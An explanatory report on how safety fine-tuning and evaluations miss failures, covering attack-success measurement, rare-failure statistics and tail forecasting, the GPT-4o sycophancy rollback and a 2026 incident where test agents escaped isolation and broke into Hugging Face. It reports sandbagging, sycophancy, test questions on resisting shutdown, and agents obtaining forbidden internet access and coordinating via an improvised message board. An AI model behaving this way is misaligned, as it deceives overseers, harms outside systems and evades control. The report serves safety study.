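# Unknown failure modes in AI systems and new vulnerabilities introduced by safety fine-tuning

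## Safety fine-tuning, evaluations and what counts as a new weakness

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after learning from vast amounts of text which token tends to come next. Companies that offer these models to the public train them further to answer questions usefully and refuse requests for help with, for example, fraud or weapons. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this further training that targets harmful behaviour. Developers also run evaluations (planned tests of what the model can do and how it behaves), usually before they release it.

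An unknown failure mode is a way a system breaks that its developers did not identify when they tested it. Safety fine-tuning can prevent such failures, but it can also introduce them, because it adjusts the same numerical weights that produce everything else the model writes, and the adjusted model can have weaknesses that the original lacked. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) counts as a vulnerability any weakness that someone can exploit or trigger by accident, so a vulnerability need not involve an attacker.

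### From base model to assistant

Developers first pre-train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). This produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions of the same sort. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that a base model also reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately, including misinformation and abuse. Pre-training does not specifically teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

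Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to respond to instructions. Developers collect pairs of a prompt and a good answer, and adjust the weights until the model finds those answers likely. For safety they mix in a second set of pairs, in which the prompt is harmful and the answer is a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P_w(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}), \qquad D = G \cup S$$

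Here $D$ is the full set of pairs, both the ordinary ones ($G$) and the ones with refusals ($S$). Each pair has a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$ with tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, and $P_w$ is the probability that a model with weights $w$ gives to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is small when the model gives the target answers high probability. Citing earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. But the loss is computed only on the examples in $D$. How the model treats a harmful request unlike any of them depends on how the training generalises.

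The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers and mark which they prefer, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, on thousands of these comparisons to predict people's preferences. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, a common shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

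Refusal training is part of both stages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes the preference data its authors built for the open Swiss model Apertus. Each harmful prompt was paired with two of the model's answers, a refusal marked as preferred and an unsafe answer marked as rejected. For harmless prompts, the helpful answer was preferred over the refusal. Only 5,088 of the 58,272 pairs concerned harmful prompts, partly because the model by then rarely produced an unsafe answer to use as the rejected one.

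A newer method, deliberative alignment, trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. In the process Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) describe in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, a stronger model receives a prompt with the relevant written policies and writes out its reasoning and a reply. Developers then delete the policies, filter out bad replies and train a weaker model on what remains, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. A round of reinforcement learning often follows.

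### Two measures and a judge

Two numbers summarize most safety tests. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under a given attack. When there is no attack, researchers tend to call this share harmful compliance. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Neither rate is very useful alone. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that a model that refused everything would score perfectly on any safety benchmark but be useless. Developers therefore report both. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which sets out the model's test results, lists a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and a low rate of refusals on harmless ones. The two rates do not always improve together. A month earlier, Anthropic had found that Claude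 Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones.

The attack success rate depends heavily on who or what judges whether an answer is harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight common evaluators to the same outputs from two Llama models under the same attack, and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One of the researchers labelled the answers by hand and put the two models at 4.2% and 5.0%, which is no real difference. Yet one automated classifier rated Llama-2 more vulnerable, and another rated Llama-3 more vulnerable. One had failed to flag most of Llama-3's answers to requests for fake news and fake reviews, and the other had flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a larger reversal from earlier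 work. Under a rule-based judge, an attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while under a ChatGPT judge the figures were 64% and 36%.

So rates from different papers cannot be compared directly. Any claim that training made a model better or worse needs the same judge and the same cut-off on both sides of the comparison.

### The evaluation gap

Even a well-judged test covers only the cases it includes. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a system's performance in pre-release tests and in real-world use, and they attribute it to three limits.

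Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. Models can use shortcuts to pick the right option in a multiple-choice test, which inflates their scores. In experiments, models have also performed worse during evaluations than in other settings, a pattern known as sandbagging.

Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues cite models that researchers fine-tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

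The remaining limit, and the most important one here, is that "pre-deployment testing cannot anticipate all future failure modes", in the review's words. A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to write a test for each way it might go wrong, and simple rewordings of harmful requests have gotten past safety fine-tuning. Better benchmarks and more data from real use would ease the other two problems and reduce this one, but they would not eliminate it, because a test set is a finite list written by people who have particular failures in mind.

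Safety fine-tuning arguably makes unknown failures harder to find. Developers tend to use the same idea of what a harmful request looks like when they train a model to refuse requests and when they later test it. When they do, the tests concentrate on the kinds of requests where training worked best.

### Losing safety and gaining weaknesses

Fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose can remove safety behaviour it already had, and the evidence for this is strong. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using only harmless data. Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. Light training on general instructions or coding tasks raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%, while the same amount of training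 on school mathematics or medical exam questions left it at 1.4% or below. All 138 versions still distinguished harmful from harmless requests internally, since a simple classifier, fitted to each original model's internal states and then frozen, could tell the two apart at the end of the request. But in the state just before the answer begins, harmful requests had drifted towards the harmless side. Fraser and colleagues saw harmfulness rise in all their open-model experiments, though far less when they trained a model on its own answers, which suggests that new content is the main cause. In OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, harmfulness fell, probably because the company adds safeguards to its fine-tuning service. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 open models, also concludes that post-training and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) may systematically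 degrade safety. Training on narrowly harmful data can have a worse effect, producing broad misbehaviour known as emergent misalignment.

The other claim, which is the subject here, is that safety fine-tuning can itself add weaknesses. This does not follow from the first claim, that safety fine-tuning can be removed. Cao and colleagues gathered strong evidence, but it concerns only removal.

### The same model, before and after

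A weakness is new if the same model did not have it before safety fine-tuning. Checking this takes more than a test of the finished product. Suppose that researchers suspect a cue, some feature of the input that may have nothing to do with its meaning, of switching refusals off. They need the failure rate of the base model and of the tuned model, each with the cue and without it. Here is an invented case:

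| Harmful requests fulfilled | Base model | After safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 95% | 1% |
| The same requests with the cue | 95% | 30% |

Safety tuning reduced the failure rate by 94 percentage points on direct requests and by 65 on requests with the cue, so it did not make the model more dangerous. It did, however, make the harmful behaviour depend on the cue. The base model failed equally often with and without the cue, while the tuned model fails thirty times as often with it, a gap of 29 points.

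A test of 1,000 direct requests would turn up about 10 failures without revealing this gap. If 20 of the 1,000 requests carried the cue, they would add about 6 failures, for a total of about 16, and a developer could easily attribute the increase to chance. To see the gap, someone would have to think of the cue first and then score the cued requests separately.

Real models show gaps like this. Neuwinger and colleagues gave Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, 200 harmful requests in English, and it fulfilled none of them. It fulfilled 13.7% of the versions translated into dozens of other languages. These figures alone cannot establish whether tuning caused the gap. If the base model complied about equally in every language, tuning created it. If the base model already complied more often outside English, some of the gap existed before tuning.

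The protective effect in the invented table is realistic. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B under random perturbations of equal strength, chosen so that the tuned model would give unsafe answers in roughly 1% to 5% of cases. At that strength, the base model gave them about half the time. Both rates come from an automated judge that flags too many answers as harmful (in a human check on a smaller Qwen model, only 14% of its flags held up), so the direction of the difference is more reliable than either figure. Neuwinger and colleagues found a similar pattern. On a multilingual set of hostile prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell from 19.8% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 0.8% in the tuned one, and from 12.2% to 0.7% in Apertus. The rate hardly changed in an updated Apertus, whose base version was already at 0.4%.

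Comparing a model before and after safety fine-tuning can reveal several kinds of problems. One is a cue that works only on the tuned model, as in the invented case.

Tuning may also introduce a kind of failure that the base model could hardly commit. False refusals are the clearest example. On a standard set of borderline prompts, they rose from 2.1% in base Apertus to 82.6% in the tuned version, although about a fifth of those prompts turned out to be harmful.

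Safety fine-tuning may also hide a failure from tests without eliminating it. Misbehaviour that any ordinary test would have caught before tuning can survive in conditions that the tests leave out. It may happen less often than before, but the developer no longer sees it in testing. The hidden failure can also depend on a cue, as it does in the invented case.

Finally, a tuned model may still have a weakness from before safety fine-tuning because the training didn't cover it. Fine-tuning failed to remove such a weakness but did not cause it. Pathmanathan and Huang offer evidence that these remnants are common even after deliberative alignment. They compared each model with an earlier version that had received ordinary instruction training but no training in safety reasoning. When the trained model gave an unsafe answer, its token probabilities and internal states were closer to the earlier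 version's than when it gave a safe one. They then had each model write eight answers and kept the one whose internal state least resembled the earlier version's, which cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark. This reduction is stronger evidence than the correlation alone that the unsafe answers stem from the earlier model.

Real cases are harder to sort into these kinds than the invented table suggests. A base model may not produce answers that anyone can score, and when only a few can be scored, chance can distort the comparison. In one multilingual test by Neuwinger and colleagues, the attack success rate was 3.1% for base Apertus and 10.5% for tuned Apertus, but at least one part of the base model's average rested on fewer than 30 scored answers. On the English prompts, the rate fell from 8.7% before tuning to 5.0% after. A difference between a base model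 and an assistant also reflects everything developers do after pre-training, so it need not come from the safety data. Training one checkpoint with and without that data gives a cleaner comparison, where researchers have the resources to do it.

Small differences in harmfulness are suspect because the random seed alone can change the score. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model several times, changing only the seed, and after four passes through the data one run had a harmfulness score of 0.73 and another had 0.82. Among Cao and colleagues' models, runs that differed only in their seed were up to 26 points apart in harmful compliance. A gap like the 29 points in the table would be convincing if it persisted across several training runs, but a gap from a single run would be a reason to train the model again.

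## Harmful answers too rare for a test set to show

A safety test can end without a single failure because the model never fails, or because it fails too rarely for a test of that size. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to a share $p$ of some kind of request, and that a developer tests it on $n$ such requests, drawn independently. The probability that all $n$ tests come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

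$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model gives no harmful answers in $n$ tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is $3/n$, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 10,000 tests with no harmful answers, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or up to 300,000 harmful answers in a billion requests of the same kind. Lowering the bound to one expected failure per billion requests would take about 3 billion tests with no harmful answers.

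Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalized it in 1983. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini for the point that very small failure probabilities take very many trials to demonstrate. Kaur adds a calculation of how much evidence a run with no failures provides. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, such a run is nearly 14 times as likely if the model fails 0.5% of the time as if it fails 1% of the time, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. AdvBench is therefore adequate for common harms but close to useless for rare ones.

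The bound also requires independent trials, which published results often lack. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had reported. One count came from repeated attempts at a single task, and others treated up to 30 attempts at a task as one trial. Such counts can't go straight into the formula. A reported "0%" with no denominator is worse, since it may have been rounded down from a nonzero rate.

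### The probability behind a refusal

A pass-or-fail test treats all refusals alike, although one model may have been very close to complying and another nowhere near it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this lost information to forecast failures that a test set is too small to contain. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same request can get a refusal now and a harmful answer on a later try. The elicitation probability of a query $x$ is the chance that one sampled answer $o$ shows the behaviour in question:

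$$p(x) = P\big(B(o) = 1 \mid x\big)$$

where $B(o)$ is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.

Many harmful questions that a model usually refuses still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open, safety-tuned models on 313 harmful questions, with no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. With 10,000 sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge scored the answers, and with this many samples even rare errors can inflate the result. If the judge had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, it would mark about 63%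 of the questions by mistake. Olmo's lower figure suggests that the judge was usually more accurate than that, but the exact shares deserve some caution.

Safety training seems to have reduced these failures without removing them. Neither group of researchers tested the same queries before and after safety training, so they cannot rule out that training created some of the failures. Training is unlikely to be the general explanation, though, because the base models compared in the previous section usually gave more harmful answers. Training can still make failures easier to miss, since a query that produces a harmful answer only once in 10,000 tries will usually pass a test.

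Jones and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities in three ways. First, they wrote one sentence containing the dangerous information and computed the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence. This takes the least compute, a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information. Second, they measured the probability of just the key word in that sentence, given the words before it. Third, they sampled many answers and counted how many contained the key word. Sampling comes closest to the real risk, but it takes a lot of compute, and 100 samples can't reliably detect a probability of one in 10,000.

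Angell and colleagues later made sampling cheaper. They shifted a model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, which gave them an unsafe version of the model, and sampled from that version. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(o_i \mid x)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(o_i \mid x)}\, B(o_i)$$

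Importance sampling estimates how often a model gives rare harmful answers by sampling from an unsafe version of the model and weighting each answer to correct for the difference. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts for a thousandth in the estimate. The technique matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights.

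### Extending the tail

Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from a few queries that are unusually likely to elicit a harmful answer. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries roughly estimates $Q(1{,}000)$ but does not directly measure $Q(100{,}000)$, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate to it.

They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Just as averages of many random quantities tend towards a normal distribution, the largest value in a large sample, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of three distributions under fairly general conditions. In the upper tail of one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a threshold falls along a straight line as the threshold rises.

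To use this, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the tiny probabilities and rises as $p$ rises. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, the assumption is that for high scores

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

with $a$ negative. They estimate $a$ and $b$ by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting $S = 1/n$ then gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, and undoing the conversion gives the probability:

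$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

(The paper prints the sign of $b$ the wrong way round in the first formula. The version here follows from the line above it.)

This invented example uses two points, while the real method uses ten. In a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The line through the two scores has $a \approx -5.68$ and $b \approx -19.5$. For 100,000 queries, the forecast score is about $-1.41$, which converts to an elicitation probability of 1.7%.

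| One query in | has an elicitation probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | measured |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | measured |
| 10,000 | $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7% | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4 to 2.67 to 1.78. A developer who saw only the test would know of no query that succeeds more often than about once in 10,000 tries, but should expect one in deployment that succeeds about once in 60.

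The theory doesn't guarantee that elicitation scores have this kind of tail. Jones and colleagues motivate the choice by analogy with the scaling laws of language model training, in which a model's loss falls predictably as computation grows. Drawing more queries and keeping the best one is a little like running an optimizer for longer. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the method has to be judged by how accurate its forecasts are.

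### How good the forecasts were

To study misuse, the researchers chose 19 pieces of information about dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries about each one. They sent the queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the actual results.

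To test for misaligned actions, the researchers gave an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions for an application). The model answered two-option questions in which one option meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In this test, a "query" is a system prompt, and its elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks the bad option.

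The forecasts cover up to three quantities. The first is the elicitation probability of the most dangerous query, and the second is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The third, used for misuse, is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query gets one try. It equals $1 - \prod_i (1 - p(x_i))$, where $p(x_i)$ is the elicitation probability of query $x_i$. This chance can be high even if every query's elicitation probability is low. With 100,000 queries that each succeed on average once in 10,000 tries, a harmful answer is practically certain.

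As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test-set scores and extrapolated from it. The table gives the mean error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Tail method | Normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: most dangerous query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
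| Misaligned actions: most dangerous system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The tail method was more accurate than the baseline in every comparison here, although the two did about equally well when the researchers combined answers across sets of ten questions. The baseline did especially badly on the share of queries above a threshold, because modestly underestimating the highest probabilities means hugely underestimating how many queries exceed it. Underestimates are also the more dangerous error, and the baseline's forecasts for the most dangerous misuse query were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

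The misuse forecasts were rough in absolute terms, with an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. Even these misses rarely mattered in practice because most of the probabilities were tiny, but a developer who needs to know whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a million could not reliably tell from these forecasts. Larger test sets reduced the average error to between 1.2 and 1.5 powers of ten with 1,000 queries.

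The most realistic experiment sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly and counted any answer containing the key word. The forecast for the most dangerous query was off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when assuming that no later query would be worse than the worst one in the test. When no test query had more than a 50% chance of producing such an answer but one in deployment did, the forecast gave warning 75% of the time. But the experiment stopped at 10,000 queries because sampling is expensive.

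The longest extrapolation from a test set to fresh queries was from 100 to 90,000, nearly three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment would take six, and the experiments did not test the method at a billion. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but report that their forecasts get worse as the number of queries grows, though more gradually than the baseline's. For the chance of at least one harmful answer, the average error rose at every step, from 1.14 orders of magnitude at 10,000 queries to 1.36 at 500,000.

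### When the line is wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) test the method's assumptions most directly in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They took real user prompts labeled toxic in a public chat dataset and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the forecast was typically too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model, with no trend by model size.

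These figures make the method look somewhat worse than it is. The forecasts used only 44 prompts, fewer than half of the smallest test set that Jones and colleagues used, and each model's figure is for the deployment size where the method did worst. In a separate analysis of one small model with a similar score, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. Forecasts of other scores, such as the length of replies, tended to be too high. So the method has no constant bias that a developer could correct for, and the direction of the error depends on the shape of the tail.

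Their analysis shows that a straight-line forecast overshoots if scores level off near a maximum and falls short if the tail is heavier than the line implies. The worst case is a rare kind of query that behaves differently from the rest. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts came from a much stronger attack. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. No curve fitted to the weaker prompts could have predicted the results of the stronger ones. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes.

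Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. On the real toxic prompts, the first attempts broke the models, which then answered most ordinary prompts with rows of asterisks. A gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and left ordinary replies intact. Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score can learn to score better without becoming safer.

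### Users who adapt

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same pool, so their experiments could not show what happens when the two differ. For ordinary users, it may be reasonable to assume that test and deployment queries are similar. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took conversations that users had with an earlier model, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, although the largest miss for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Changes in what users asked would alone have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold. That estimate covers ordinary ChatGPT traffic over a few months, and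 Williams and colleagues warn against assuming it holds when a model gains new abilities.

Attackers are a harder case, because they look for whatever the test left out. Even innocent rewording can make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to get around any safeguards. For one question, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 went from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A test set with one phrasing of each question would be a poor guide to what a user who rephrases could get. When the researchers included the rephrasings in the test, they could predict the worst case among unseen queries well. But the unseen set was little more than twice as large as the test set, and a random split would have put versions of the same questions in both.

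Forecasts can handle an attacker who only repeats the same attack. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, modelled how success probabilities vary between harmful requests and derived a formula for the share that succeed at least once in $N$ tries:

$$\text{success}(N) \approx 1 - C N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on that variation. From 100 tries per request, they predicted success rates after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that the attack that is stronger on the first try may not stay ahead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes simple random changes to the text started behind a more sophisticated one and had overtaken it by the fifteenth try. But Feng and colleagues fit their formula to one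 attack, one model and one set of requests, and they caution that a change in the requests can change the whole extrapolation. An attacker who switches methods after 50 failures is outside the forecast.

### Only failures with a name

Every forecast in this section starts with a definition of the behaviour. Jones and colleagues had to choose the 19 pieces of information and a key word for each before they could compute anything, and their results don't apply to any other piece of information. The method can forecast a failure that is too rare to have appeared yet, but only if someone has already thought to look for it.

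Methods that estimate rare events directly, without extrapolating, also need someone to supply a severity score. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into stages. They find the most severe fraction of replies in a first sample, generate new prompts near the ones that caused them, and repeat with a higher threshold. If one prompt in ten passes each of four stages, the final event has a probability of one in 10,000, which the researchers can estimate without waiting for the event to happen by chance. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models produce extremely long replies. Because the prompts come from an artificial distribution, Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities should not be read as rates in real use.

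Searching for failures by optimizing prompts against a model also requires a target, so it doesn't avoid the problem. Jones and colleagues add that such a search can find failures too rare to matter, or miss common ones because it covered the wrong prompts.

Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, comes closer to searching for failures nobody has named, because an auditor can read the new replies without a fixed list of what might be wrong. But this method is again limited by sample size. In their example, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is about 10%. Even if a million simulated conversations showed no failures, the failure rate could still be three in a million.

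## Failures no test was looking for: GPT-4o's flattery and the 2026 test escapes

Testing can miss common failures as well as rare ones. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT chatbot, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew it within days. A small test would probably have exposed this, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured it. In 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused harm during testing, before any release, when they got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers.

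### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see from early use and feedback that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the effect, and on Monday it started moving users back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, short explanation. In it, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had skewed the model towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

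Willison (2025), a software developer, had found that post "relatively thin", but he compared the longer account of May 2 to a good post-mortem of a service outage. In that account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI recognised this behaviour as a safety concern for people who were emotionally dependent on the model or in poor mental health.

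The flattery came from changes to the reward, the score that OpenAI uses in reinforcement learning. It combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI believes that the update as a whole weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

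For example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9 (these numbers are invented). If only the primary signal counts, training favours the frank answer. If user ratings make up 30% of the score, the frank answer gets $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.68$ and the flattering one gets $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.69$, so training favours the flattering answer.

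OpenAI did not isolate the ratings as the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. Its early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. The previous version was more balanced, so the update clearly made the flattery worse. The new signal was meant to make answers more useful, and the weakness came from post-training more broadly rather than from safety fine-tuning.

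### Good results and an uneasy feeling

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. The safety evaluations, which could block a release, mostly covered harm by malicious users. Sycophancy mainly hurts people with no bad intentions, by giving them answers they like. OpenAI had some evaluations of other misbehaviour, such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

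The company then gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in ordinary use, and they seemed to like it. But the trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and OpenAI had just added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training. If people rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that counts those ratings. The trial therefore had little chance of showing that pleasing users was the problem.

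The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some said GPT-4o's behaviour felt slightly off. Sycophancy was not explicitly on their list of things to check, and several were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and satisfied users and decided to launch the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

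Sycophancy was a known problem. OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave) explicitly discourages it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had not yet turned any of that work into a release test, and nobody had established that this version was sycophantic.

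After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some users try certain models early and to announce even subtle updates. It had expected the April update to be minor and had not announced it in advance.

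### Agents that left OpenAI's test

Developers test how well their models can attack computer systems to learn what safeguards a release will need. One of OpenAI's tests was ExploitGym, a set of 898 attack tasks. The company ran it on agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by running commands and using software tools. It switched off some safeguards because they would have hidden what the models could do. That is reasonable if the agents cannot reach systems outside the test. In its first disclosure, on July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated".

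The isolation failed, and between July 11 and 13 agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find solutions to their test tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, though agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

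Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data. On July 19 an alert inside OpenAI led its staff to the agents, and on July 20 they connected the agents' activity to the intrusion.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Around May 26, according to its incident report, an internal team saw an agent get forbidden internet access and use an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI repaired the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on July 7. By July 8 agents had found another way onto the internet.

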